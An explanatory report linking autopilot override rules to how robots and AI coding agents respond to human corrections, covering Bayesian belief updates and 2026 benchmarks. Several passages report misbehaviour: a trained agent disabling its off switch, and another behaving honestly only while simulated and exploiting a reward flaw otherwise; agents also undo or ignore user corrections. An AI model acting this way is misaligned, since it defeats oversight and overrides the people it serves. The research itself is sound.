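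The Nagoya accident prompted the FAA to form a team to study how crews interact with cockpit automation, and the team reported in 1996. The proposal drew on the team's work, American 107 and other events. AIN's *Autopilot safety fears prompt airworthiness rewrite* (2006), an article in an aviation trade publication, also lists a fatal accident in September 1999 among the reasons for the proposal.

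The rule took effect on May 11, 2006, and the eCFR still showed the 2006 text in June 2026. Its central requirement on override is that the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls. A related provision requires that pilots be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while the autothrust is on, and that the autothrust's response to an override not create a potential hazard.

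The FAA used "potential hazard" to mean both danger during the push itself and a situation that would become dangerous if something else happened next, such as the autopilot disengaging or the pilot suddenly letting go. The FAA's example is a "jackknife", in which the stabilizer and the elevators oppose each other. The rule therefore covers the opposing output that builds up during an override, as in the worked example.

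A separate paragraph limits the jolt when the autopilot disengages. Under normal conditions, the jolt must be no worse than a minor transient, a disturbance that does not significantly reduce safety margins and that the crew can easily handle. Under failures or severe conditions, the rule allows a significant transient, which could cause non-fatal injuries. The size of the jolt a manufacturer may allow therefore depends on whether an override counts as a normal condition.

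Some in the industry objected to calling override normal. One member of the group that helped draft the rule feared that people would see override as an ordinary way to switch off an autopilot. The aircraft manufacturer Dassault argued that existing aircraft had an excellent safety record and that pilots were responsible for understanding their systems and using them properly, but it supported feasible steps to protect against override.

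The FAA replied that training does not always stop pilots from overriding an autopilot. They may need to avoid another aircraft or may want to help the autopilot, and the outcome has to be safe either way. The FAA said override was not the preferred way to disengage, but designers had to expect it. It also declined to ban override, because overriding might be the crew's last means of regaining control after a failure or in an emergency.

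The two sides disagreed partly about how often overriding an autopilot leads to a serious upset, which accident reports cannot show. The reports record overrides that ended badly, but not how often a pilot leans on the column for a few seconds, remembers the autopilot and presses the disconnect button. For example, five serious upsets would produce the same accident reports whether pilots had overridden their autopilots 500 times, a risk of 1 percent per override, or 500,000 times, a risk of 1 in 100,000.

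We cannot judge from the number of upsets whether Airbus or Douglas had the safer design without knowing how often their pilots overrode the autopilots. The FAA acknowledged that the existing systems had flown safely for millions of hours, and that the new requirements might not have prevented the earlier accidents. It estimated that the rule would pay for itself if it averted seven accidents in 34 years. The stronger argument for changing the designs is that flight recorders showed the stabilizer moving against the pilot at Nagoya, and the same thing could happen again on any aircraft with the same logic.

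The rule applies to new designs and some major changes, so it did not require airlines to refit existing fleets. The FAA told FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, that large airliners had already received voluntary upgrades, so the rule mainly affected business jets. The European regulator, EASA, proposed revising its own rule to match. According to the FAA, the two versions differ slightly in wording but have the same effect.

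### Choosing the force threshold

The rule doesn't specify the force at which the autopilot must disconnect. The FAA's guidance gives one figure, 25 pounds at the column or wheel, which some aircraft types use outside the approach. Higher forces have proved acceptable for approach, landing and go-around on some aircraft, because they reduce unwanted disconnections. Manufacturers don't have to follow the guidance and can show by other means that their design is safe.

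| Autopilot | What makes it disengage under an override |
|---|---|
| A300-600 before modification, above 1,500 feet | About 33 pounds on the column |
| A300-600 before modification, below 1,500 feet in land or go-around mode | No column force |
| A300-600 after modification, above 400 feet in land or go-around mode | About 33 pounds on the column |
| A300-600 after modification, below 400 feet in land or go-around mode | No column force |
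| MD-11 in the 1990s | Elevator too far from its commanded position; about 50 pounds on flight 706, by the NTSB's account |
| FAA guidance, outside the approach | A significant force; 25 pounds on some types |

If the force needed to disengage the autopilot is set too high, the pilot is already applying a large force when it disengages, and the stabilizer may be far out of position. If it is set too low, an accidental bump can switch off the autopilot. *SE032*, a set of design goals for automatic flight systems, includes both concerns. Under its goals, the autopilot should respond to the pilot's force on the controls, but its internal monitors should not disconnect it while it is properly correcting a deviation.

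A low switch-off threshold limits how much opposing output can build up. In the worked example, the controller's output eventually matches any steady push. Suppose the controller switches off automatically when the push exceeds 8. A steady push of 7 leaves it on, and its output grows to 7 in the opposite direction. If the operator then switches it off, the actuator freezes at that output, and y moves to +7 when the operator lets go. With a threshold of 3, a push that leaves the controller on can't produce more than 3 of opposing output.

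Autotrim can move an aircraft's stabilizer a long way in response to even a moderate, sustained push, so the FAA's guidance also covers pushes below the threshold. Under this guidance, the automatic trim should not oppose the pilot so far that the aircraft would move unacceptably if the autopilot then disengaged. This applies to small, slow pushes, including those the pilot makes by accident or to "assist" the autopilot.

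According to the guidance, the force needed to disengage an autopilot may also differ from the force needed to move the elevator against it. If it takes 15 pounds to move the elevator and 33 to disengage the autopilot, a pilot pushing with 25 pounds will see the aircraft respond and could reasonably conclude that the push is working, even though the autopilot is still on. At Nagoya, the crew brought the aircraft back close to its approach path this way while the stabilizer went fully nose-up.

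Under the guidance, an autopilot may stay on while the pilot overrides it, as long as sustained force on the controls does not create a hazard, even if the pilot then lets go abruptly. The guidance generally favors keeping the autopilot on when the aircraft is out of trim. If the autopilot is designed to disconnect automatically in that state, the crew must first get an alert, early enough to recognize the problem and take over.

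Alerts also change how manufacturers test an autopilot disconnection. Under the FAA's proposal, manufacturers assume that the pilot's hands are off the controls if there is no alert. Recognizing the upset normally takes the pilot less than a second. The test pilot then has to wait at least three more seconds in cruise before starting to recover, or one second on approach, where pilots are watching more closely. With an alert, the manufacturer can leave out these delays, because the pilot should already be holding the controls and expecting the jolt.

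## Corrections as evidence about the goal in theory and robot experiments

An autopilot can use only the force of a pilot's push, but an agent that estimates how likely its goal is to be right can also use a correction to learn what the person wants. It can compare the probability that the person would make this correction if the goal were right with the probability that they would make it if the goal were wrong. If the two probabilities differ, the correction is evidence about what the person wants.

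An agent treats a correction as a disturbance when it gives the correction the same probability whatever the person wants. The agent then learns nothing about its goal from the correction, so its confidence does not change. Losey and colleagues express the same condition in the mathematics of robot control, where a robot that treats pushes as random disturbances models them with a uniform distribution that does not depend on the person's objective.

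### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent has written a settings file and a person changes one line of it. Before the edit, the agent was 90 percent sure that its version was what the person wanted. If the agent is right, the person makes this edit with a probability of 0.05, perhaps by mistake. If the agent is wrong, the probability is only 0.6, because people overlook some errors and tolerate others.

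Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the agent's new confidence:

P(right | edit) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.105 ≈ 0.43

The agent's confidence falls to about 43 percent, so it should either keep the edit or ask. If one of the two versions is the wanted one, and a wanted file scores 1 and an unwanted one 0, keeping the edit scores 0.57 on average and restoring the old line scores 0.43. A truthful answer from the person guarantees the wanted file, so asking is the best choice if the interruption takes less than 0.43 off the score.

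An agent that treats the edit as uninformative uses 0.6 for both probabilities, so they cancel out of the formula and its confidence stays at 90 percent. It then restores its own version. Restoring is sensible given that confidence, but the agent's assumption about why people make edits is mistaken.

The ratio of the two probabilities, here 12 to 1, determines how far the agent's confidence moves. If the agent starts at 90 percent, any ratio above 9 takes its confidence below 50 percent. An agent that starts surer needs more evidence to fall that far. The table shows what happens if the agent restores its version and the person makes the same edit again, assuming the same probabilities apply each time.

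| Confidence before the edit | After one edit | After the second edit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 6% |
| 99% | 89% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 87% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agent that starts 99 percent certain undoes the person's edit once and then gives way, but the agent that starts 100 percent certain never does, even though it uses the right probabilities for the edit. It therefore behaves like an agent that sees no information in the edit. Both restore their own version however often the person repeats the edit, much as an integrator cancels a steady push for as long as it lasts.

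A person who reads the file and changes nothing also gives the first agent evidence, raising its confidence from 90 to about 96 percent.

### Cancelling, ignoring and learning

A system cancels a correction when it acts to undo it or get around it. For example, a coding agent might notice a changed line and put the old one back. A system ignores a correction when it carries on as it would have without it. An agent that never rereads the file is ignoring the edit, even if it later overwrites the line from a stale copy. A system learns from a correction when it changes its estimate of what the person wants and then behaves differently, as when an agent keeps the changed line and applies the same preference in the next file.

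Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, examined how an agent's training can lead it to cancel or ignore corrections. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Normally the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, determines which action is taken. In their model, something else, such as a human supervisor, a safety filter or a damaged motor, can substitute a different action. They call this a modified-action Markov decision process. It adds only a function that gives the probability of each action actually being taken, given the situation and the policy.

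Some training methods judge a policy only by the total reward it collects, including reward from substituted actions. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and move toward the highest-scoring ones, work this way. If interruptions lower the score, training favors any policy that avoids them, whether by hiding from the supervisor or disabling the off switch. Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy meets this training objective exactly when it is the best possible policy for the situation that includes the interference. This compensating response corresponds to cancelling.

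Q-learning, a widely used method, instead learns a value for each action in each situation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the situation, a the action and R the immediate reward. The last term is the expected value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′, reduced by a factor γ because it comes later. The "max" assumes that the agent will be free to take that action, and the equation has no term for a supervisor who might prevent it. The result is the ignoring response, in which Q-learning arrives at the same policy it would have learned without interference, provided that it keeps trying every action in every situation.

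The difference appeared in a small simulated world where a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. The agent trained with evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, and the Q-learning agent left it alone. In another world, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its actions became random. The agent trained with evolution strategies avoided the whisky, but the Q-learning agent drank it because it also ignored the loss of control over its actions.

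In a third experiment, the agent could do a task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward to get more of it. Before letting the agent act for real, the supervisor ran its policy in a simulation and forced it to abort if it exploited the flaw there. The Q-learning agent ignored the supervisor rather than obeying it. It kept trying to exploit the flaw and was stopped every time, which greatly reduced its reward. The agent trained with evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Both results held in all 100 training runs.

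Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent is preferable because its attempts let the supervisor see that something is wrong with the reward. But the agent still tries to take the forbidden action, and only the supervisor's veto stops it. Neither agent learned anything about what the supervisor wanted, because the reward was fixed throughout. A system can learn this only if it is uncertain about its objective.

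These proofs cover agents that store a separate value for each combination of situation and action. They don't predict what a language model will do, since its training combines several methods and it can read the reason for a correction.

### Robots that learn from a push

*Physical Interaction as Communication* and the two conference papers it expands, from 2017 and 2018, introduced the idea that a robot should treat a push as evidence about its objective. Earlier robots either resisted a push or yielded to it, but in both cases they mostly returned to their planned path afterward. Losey and colleagues point out that returning to the planned path amounts to keeping complete confidence in the original objective.

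In their alternative, the robot scores a path by a few features, such as its length, its height above the table and its distance from the person. Each feature has a weight, and only the person knows the right weights. The robot assumes that people are more likely to make pushes that lead to a better result by those weights, and that they prefer not to push at all. In principle it could then use Bayes' rule, as in the file example, for every possible set of weights. That takes too long for an arm in motion, so the robot keeps a single best estimate and updates it in four steps:

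1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, to estimate the path the person had in mind.
2. It adds up each feature along the bent path and along the planned one.
3. It shifts each weight in proportion to the difference.
4. It plans the rest of the movement again with the new weights.

The third step is the learning rule:

new weights = old weights + α · (features of the person's path − features of the robot's path)

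The constant α sets how much the robot learns from one push. If the person's path scores 0.7 for closeness to the table and the robot's path scores 0.4, an α of 0.5 raises the weight for closeness by 0.15. Because the robot has changed its objective as well as its path, it will also stay low over a second table that the person has not pushed it toward.

In a simulation, one robot bent its path after each push but did not update its weights, so each correction had only a local effect. A second robot, which learned from the pushes by updating its weights, needed fewer corrections, and after four it kept its cup of coffee clear of a laptop without help. The first robot preserved the person's corrections, which is better than cancelling them, but the person had to continue making new ones.

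Losey and colleagues then compared the learning robot with one that treated pushes as disturbances. Ten people each worked with both versions of a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The arm started with a wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Participants saw the desired movement beforehand and had to correct the arm with as little effort as possible. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm followed the desired path more closely. They also rated the learning robot higher in most respects.

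| What participants rated | Robot that treats pushes as disturbances | Robot that learns from pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The last difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not show that learning made the robot easier to predict. One participant felt that a hard enough push sometimes made the robot "fall into another mode". Pilots can have similar difficulty keeping track of an autopilot's mode. A system that changes its target after a correction has to show people what the new target is.

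The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters assigned their preferences. The robot's short list of features already included the relevant one. The study therefore shows that a robot can learn a preference from a push if it already represents that kind of preference, but not that it can discover a new kind this way.

### What exactly was the person correcting?

A single push usually changes several things. Someone who pushes a cup lower may also tilt it by accident, and a robot that takes the whole push as deliberate will learn to tilt cups. Losey and colleagues tried updating only the feature that the push changed most.

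Twelve people tested the remedy against the original rule. It led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and when both the height and the tilt needed correcting, the robot's final objective was more accurate. When only the height was wrong, the robot learned the height less accurately but was better at leaving the tilt alone. The remedy had no significant effect on how long or how hard people pushed.

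*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) offers another way to reduce the ambiguity, which is to keep the robot's movement fixed and let the person rearrange the scene until the movement is acceptable. Someone who drags the arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, path length and distance from the table edge, but if they move the laptop instead, only the laptop can explain the correction. Editing the scene can also express preferences that moving the robot cannot, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop.

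In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. One of the four models tested identified the laptop as the relevant object when the corrections moved the laptop, but none did when the corrections moved the robot. The researchers produced the corrections themselves and have not yet studied how other people would choose between moving the robot and moving the scene. The approach is still the closest robotic counterpart to a human edit, which also changes particular items and leaves everything else unchanged.

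The timing of a correction is also informative about the person's goal. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) trained a model to predict when people would correct a robot arm, then combined the timing with the direction they first moved it. This improved early guesses about where the person wanted the arm to go, but helped little with the precise position.

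Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people to learn how people value a robot's behavior. They assumed that a correction was better than what the robot had been about to do, but not that it was the best possible movement. They also assumed that people judged the robot's behavior to be getting steadily worse until they corrected it. A model built on this second assumption predicted the time until a correction with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for a model that used only the corrections. A model that combined both kinds of information predicted the timing and inferred the goal well, even for people whose corrections were not used to train it. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the results to control a robot.

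### Corrections that are mistaken or accidental

People also correct robots that are doing nothing wrong. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot appeared more competent. Unnecessary corrections make any correction weaker evidence about the goal. If the person in the file example edits a correct file with a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.05, the agent's confidence falls only to 69 percent, and it would restore its own version unless asking the person had little downside.

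In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that corrections were often imperfect even when the robot did need help. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. They tended to take over when the robot had made no progress for a while, not when it made a single bad move. The researchers compared the people's actions with those the fully trained robot would have taken in the same situations, and the robot's actions scored at least as well.

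They therefore treat a correction as a suggestion about what to try. The robot gets a small bonus reward for the steps in which a person has taken over, which draws it toward similar actions. A second estimate, based on the task reward alone, keeps the bonus from spreading to the mistakes that led to the takeover. The bonus has less influence as people step in less often. On a task in which two arms put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, the robot succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best rival method never succeeded.

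"Imperfect" here means imperfect by the task reward, which the researchers wrote. The robot learns from people how to reach a fixed goal, not whether the goal is right. This suits a task such as inserting a bottle, where nobody disputes what counts as success. But if a person steps in because they want something the reward leaves out, the influence of their corrections will fade and the robot will return to the original goal. Losey and colleagues' robot would change its goal, as long as the missing preference was one of its listed features.

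Some contacts are not corrections. A person may bump into a robot arm while reaching for something else. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) describes systems that first detect a contact, then classify it as intentional or unintentional. They may also try to infer what the person intended, but only if the contact was intentional. If the classification is wrong, the robot may learn from an accidental bump or dismiss a real correction.

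An agent can also account for accidental changes in its probabilities. Suppose that in 30 percent of cases something changes the settings file in this way by accident, whatever the person wants, and that the original figures apply in the other 70 percent. The probability of the edit is then about 0.34 if the agent is right and 0.72 if it is wrong. One edit lowers the agent's confidence that it is right from 90 to 81 percent, so it would still restore its version. The more accidents an agent expects, the more it behaves like one that treats corrections as uninformative.

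Another safeguard is to give less weight to corrections that the robot's model cannot explain. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work by Bobu and others that does this, because a correction may concern something the robot has no feature for, which would teach it the wrong lesson. But a robot with an incomplete model will also discount the corrections that could show what is missing. The robot may have good reason to ask the person about a correction it cannot explain.

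### When a person really is a disturbance

Sometimes a person affects a robot's work without trying to correct it. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for these cases. An AI agent directs the robot by calling a separate program trained to control its movements. Normally the agent has to wait for each call to finish, and somebody may walk into the robot's path during the wait. In this system, the agent also writes a short monitoring program, called a tripwire, for each call. The tripwire checks the camera images for events such as a person coming too close. When it detects one, it stops the robot and returns control to the agent.

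The researchers tested the system in 168 simulated kitchen scenes with a scripted human figure. The figure might mop the floor in the robot's way, move a plate the robot needed, chop food nearby or change a fixture, for example by closing the refrigerator. The robot failed if it touched the figure. The strongest control program completed 62 percent of the tasks by itself, but only 21 percent with the figure present.

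| With the person present, strongest control program | Agent that waits for each call to finish | Agent with tripwires |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without contact | 31.0% | 38.7% |
| The same, in scenes where the person changes a fixture | 28.6% | 40.5% |
| Scenes with contact, out of 168 | 66 | 32 |

In trials, a real robot arm had to hang up a mug or a towel while a person got in the way or took the object. The system with tripwires succeeded 25 times out of 40, and the agent that waited succeeded 5 times.

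Always yielding to the person did not work well either. Chen and colleagues tried a fixed rule that held the robot still whenever the person was within 0.6 meters. With this rule, the robot avoided contact slightly more often than with the tripwires that the agent rewrote as it went along, but it completed only 16 percent of its tasks. Autopilot designers face a similar trade-off when they choose a force threshold.

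A robot is right to treat a person mopping the floor as a disturbance. The person would be standing there whatever the robot's task was, so their position is almost no evidence of what anybody wants from the robot. The refrigerator case is less clear. If the person closes a door the robot needs open, then under the benchmark, the robot should "restore the required state or adjust its plan". Reopening the door counts as correct because the human figure follows a script and the robot's instructions never change.

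In a real kitchen, a person might close the refrigerator out of habit, or because the robot has left it open for too long. In the second case, a robot that reopens the door undoes a correction. The door looks the same either way, so the robot would have to ask, or use other evidence to judge how likely each explanation is. None of the 168 scenes includes a person who closes the door to correct the robot, so a robot could do well on all of them without being able to recognize such a correction.

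## Controlled tests of AI agents whose work has been changed

Researchers can test how an AI agent responds to a correction by changing its work partway through a task. Three research groups ran experiments of roughly this kind in 2026. In the largest, a simulated user kept inserting wrong code into a program that an agent was repairing. The strongest agents usually acted against the wrong code, while weaker ones more often left it in and failed the task. It is hard to tell whether the strong agents used good judgment or disregarded the user, because either would have led to a high score.

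### A simulated user who inserts wrong code

Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, tested nine models on a set of tasks called SWE-Touch. They had found that 59 percent of the real coding sessions they analyzed contained file changes attributed to the user. Earlier tests of coding agents let simulated users send messages but not edit files.

The main test uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software. For each task, the agent gets a description of the fault and a copy of the program. It succeeds if its repair passes tests that check that the fault is fixed and nothing else has broken.

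The researchers prepared a wrong edit for each task in three steps:

1. They had three models attempt the task, to find the lines of code that matter for the repair.
2. Another AI agent wrote a small edit near those lines, based on a plausible misunderstanding of the task. The edits change seven lines on average.
3. They ran the tests to confirm that the edit did not fix the fault by itself, and that adding a known correct repair on top of it did not fix the fault either.

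For 150 tasks, the edit passed all the checks. For another 42, the known repair no longer fitted the edited file, but the researchers used the edit anyway because the agents never saw that repair. They found no suitable edit for the remaining eight tasks and sent only messages.

When an agent reads or changes the relevant lines, the test system inserts the edit and sends a message from the simulated user. It tries this up to three times with the same edit, which can leave several copies in the file if the agent has not removed the first. The system inserted the edit all three times in 82 percent of runs.

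The results need to be interpreted in light of the user's messages, which the language model GPT-4o wrote while playing a developer who is confident, protective of the edit and mistaken. It was instructed to ask the agent to continue from the edit in the first message, claim to have already checked the code in the second, and insist that the agent stop reverting or rewriting it in the third. In one message, it told the agent to "continue building on this implementation instead of questioning or reverting it".

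Each model attempted every task three times alone and three times with the wrong edits. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with changes calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Working alone | With wrong edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | −9.5 |
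| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | −11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | −4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 |

The average fall was 7.7 points. For Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, the fall was about as large as the variation between repeated runs under the same conditions, so the edits may have had almost no effect on how often these two succeeded. The other models varied widely. MiniMax M2.7 did slightly better than Qwen 3.7 Max when working alone but much worse with the edits.

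An agent might fail because any unexpected change confuses it, even a correct one. To check this, the researchers gave seven of the models a helpful edit, a small piece of the correct repair that was not enough to finish the task. Success fell by 0.1 points on average, compared with 7.2 points when the same models were given wrong edits.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the helpful edit appeared once and the wrong one up to three times. But in a smaller test, inserting the wrong edit only once lowered MiniMax M2.7's score by 12 points, the same as inserting it three times, so repetition doesn't explain the difference for that model.

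Tan and colleagues also used 25 tasks from each of two collections of longer tasks, running each task twice per condition. Success fell by 4.9 points on the first collection and 3.4 on the second. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 showed no drop on the first but fell by 10 and 8 points on the second, though the samples were so small that 10 points is only five runs.

### Why the agents failed

The researchers examined 526 failed runs in which the model had solved the same task when working alone. In 63.3 percent of these runs, the user's wrong code was still active at the end. In 13.9 percent, the agent had replaced it with something else wrong, and in 11.6 percent, the agent had corrected only part of the problem.

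MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the wrong code in more than 70 percent of their failures. Claude Opus 4.8 kept it in only 17.2 percent and more often wrote a faulty replacement. The percentages for Claude Opus 4.8 are consistent with a total of only 29 failures, so they are much less certain than the overall figure.

When the weaker models failed, they typically left the user's change in place even though it prevented them from completing their task. This is the reverse of what happened at Nagoya, where the autopilot worked against the first officer's push. An agent stops when it judges the task finished, and it may not have run a test that would have revealed the remaining error.

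Taking more steps did not reliably help either. With the edits, DeepSeek V4 Pro took about five more steps per task and lost 11 points, while GPT 5.5 took about two fewer steps and lost 1.3 points.

Another experiment by Tan and colleagues makes less certain their suggestion that models which keep the wrong code tend to defer to the user. For four models, they separated the message from the edit and ran each combination once on the 200 tasks. The table shows the change in success rate compared with the model working alone. One percentage point is two tasks.

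| Model | Messages only | Edit only | Messages and edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

When the edit came with no message, and so no request to keep anything, MiniMax M2.7 still lost 9.5 points, most of what it lost with the messages. Obedience to the messages therefore cannot explain most of its losses. It may have mistaken the inserted lines for part of the original program or missed them.

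*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) compares the file contents in an agent's record to cached copies of data stored elsewhere. An agent with an out-of-date copy can cause the lost edits that users complain about, and it can also leave a bad edit in place without noticing it.

### Messages that misled the agents

Some of the messages misled the agents about what the user had done. In one task, a program that renamed a database record saved the new name to the wrong database. The correct fix was to specify the database in the save command, but the simulated user's edit made the program skip the renaming for every database except the default one.

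GLM 5.1 made the correct repair. The user's next message praised that repair and asked the agent to keep building on it, without mentioning the edit that skipped the renaming. The agent reread the file and ran some tests, but the run failed. A real user who had inserted those lines would probably have known what the lines did.

In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the messages altogether. It described the first one as "injected text" and continued with its own repair. Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or command output. Claude's repair was correct, but Claude never removed the user's code, so three copies remained in the file, and the task failed.

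In this run, Claude dismissed the user's correction but did not undo the user's edit. Its remarks refer to text in its command output, so the message apparently did not look like one from the user. OpenAI provides a separate way for users to send GPT-6 corrections while it is working. An agent that receives messages this way has less reason to mistake them for an attack, so the tests of messages in SWE-Touch may not predict how it will respond.

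### How often the agents opposed the edit

Success rates don't directly show what an agent did with an edit, so Tan and colleagues also classified how the agents behaved after the final insertion. They counted an agent as opposing the edit if it removed or replaced the edit, or explicitly rejected it and started on something incompatible. GPT 5.5 opposed the edit in 90 percent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 80 percent.

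These percentages come from only ten runs per model. GPT 5.5 opposed the edit in nine runs, which is compatible with a true rate between about 56 and nearly 100 percent. Claude opposed it in eight, which is compatible with a rate between about 44 and 97 percent.

Where possible, the researchers also chose runs so that about half had succeeded and half had failed. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 79 percent of all its runs. Since the edits were meant to prevent success, an agent that succeeded had usually dealt with the edit. GPT 5.5 may therefore oppose such edits even more often than the sample suggests.

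Across all nine models, agents opposed the final edit in 64 of the 90 runs, kept it in 25, and showed no clear response in one. Eighteen of the 64 runs still failed, so removing the wrong code did not guarantee a correct repair.

GPT 5.5 classified the runs, although it was also one of the models being tested and had powered the agent that wrote the wrong edits. The researchers hid each model's name from it and had it classify every run twice. They don't report comparing its classifications with human judgments.

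### Good judgment or disregard for the user?

SWE-Touch rewards agents for removing the user's code, because that code is wrong by design. An agent that restored its own version after every human edit, without considering whether the edit was right, would also score well.

Success after a helpful edit does not show that the agent kept the edit, because an agent that can solve the task alone could delete it, write its own repair and still succeed. Tan and colleagues report how often agents succeeded after helpful edits, but not how often the agents kept those edits. The table shows the expected results for three imaginary agents that can all solve the task alone.

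| Imaginary agent | Wrong edit | Helpful edit | Correct edit that conflicts with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each edit on its merits | Succeeds | Succeeds | Keeps the edit or asks |
| Always restores its own version | Succeeds | Succeeds | Undoes the edit |
| Keeps every edit | Fails | Succeeds | Keeps the edit |

The first two agents' results match each other on both wrong and helpful edits. They differ only in the case shown in the last column, which SWE-Touch does not test.

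An agent may well have good reasons to remove a wrong edit. On the belief-update account of corrections, an edit is only one piece of evidence about what the person wants. If the agent runs the program and sees it fail, that is evidence too, since the user asked for a working repair and would probably be unhappy with a broken one.

However, the user has asked the agent up to three times to keep the edit. In a real project, the user may have the authority to decide, even if they are mistaken. A considerate agent might leave the edit in place, explain that it makes the program fail and wait for an answer, but SWE-Touch would score that run as a failure.

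The researchers present the test as a controlled extreme case, not as typical collaboration. They suggest that future training should cover helpful, ambiguous and conflicting edits, so that agents don't automatically accept or revert users' changes.

### Repairs that agents later undid

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) studied what agents do after an error. They collected errors that agents had made during ordinary tasks, then had other agents resume from just after each one. In one case, a user had asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent bought a share instead and told the user the stock was on the list.

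In one part of the study, the test system repaired the error before the new agent took over. Ten models each resumed from 18 repaired states. The agents undid the repair at least once in 20 of the 180 runs, and in 17 of those the repair was still undone at the end.

All ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They ranged in size from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-235B and included versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and gpt-oss. Dokme and colleagues give one total for all ten, so the result could reflect a general tendency or the behavior of a few weak models. They also don't give a cause for each reversal.

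The agent was probably not deliberately resisting a person. The test system added the repair to the agent's record as an ordinary tool use. The agent received no message about a correction and no indication that a person was involved.

Agents also undid repairs that they had made themselves. In another part of the study, open-weight models received instructions for repairing similar errors, and they repaired the error in 57 runs. In 10 of those runs (18 percent), the agent later undid the repair after taking actions that the user had not requested. The rate was 11 percent for repairs made by the test system. The two groups of errors are not identical, so the difference may not mean much, but the agents do not seem to have singled out repairs that they had not made.

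More likely, the agents lost track of what they had repaired or repeated the reasoning that led to the error. The original requests and earlier steps were still in the record. In a set of customer-service tasks, some models that never repaired an error later changed the same account again, for instance by switching roaming back on for the wrong phone line.

The study also tested corrections in words. Some agents were told in one sentence that an earlier action in the conversation had been a mistake. Others were also told which action. The agents fixed the error in about 2 percent of runs, the same as with no help. With detailed repair instructions, they fixed it in 11 percent.

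These figures are low partly because the errors were hard to fix. The researchers knew how to fix only 57 of the 129, and had proved that 15 could not be fixed. Even so, most models carried on after a plain notice much as they would have without it, in effect ignoring a correction.

Unlike the older models, GPT-6.1-sol, the newest in the study, could sometimes use a short correction in the customer-service tasks. It fixed 24 percent of the errors unaided, 29 percent after a notice, 37 percent when told which action was wrong and 42 percent when given repair instructions.

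### Showing an agent who changed what

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested a version of the idea that an agent might treat a change with more respect if it knew somebody else had made it on purpose. They found the opposite, though the other editor in their experiment was an AI agent, not a person.

Researchers gave two agents separate tasks in the same program. The tasks often required different changes to the same code. In one pair, the first task was to make a function stricter about which names it accepted, and the second was to let it accept names containing dots. One function can do both, but pasting the two solutions together does not work.

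In the relevant trials, the agents took turns, each starting with the files as the other had left them. Some agents could see only the current files, while others could also read the edit history, which showed what the previous agent had changed. The researchers expected the history to help agents preserve each other's work.

The second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 15 percent of handoffs without the history and 30 percent with it. The researchers counted a handoff as an overwrite when the second agent removed at least half of the lines the first had just added.

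In 15 percent of four-turn trials without the history, and 39 percent with it, an agent restored lines that the other had removed. The history also made it easier to bring old code back, since agents could use standard commands to return to an earlier version. When two agents alternately delete and restore the same lines, the result is fairly close to a force fight, although neither agent's effort has to grow.

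According to Mediratta and colleagues, the agents often interpreted the earlier edits as a failed attempt at their own task. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same lines as part of the existing program and built on them.

The instructions may have contributed to this misunderstanding. The second agent was told to continue from where another agent had left off in the files, but not that the first agent had a different task. It could see from the history who had made each change, but not why.

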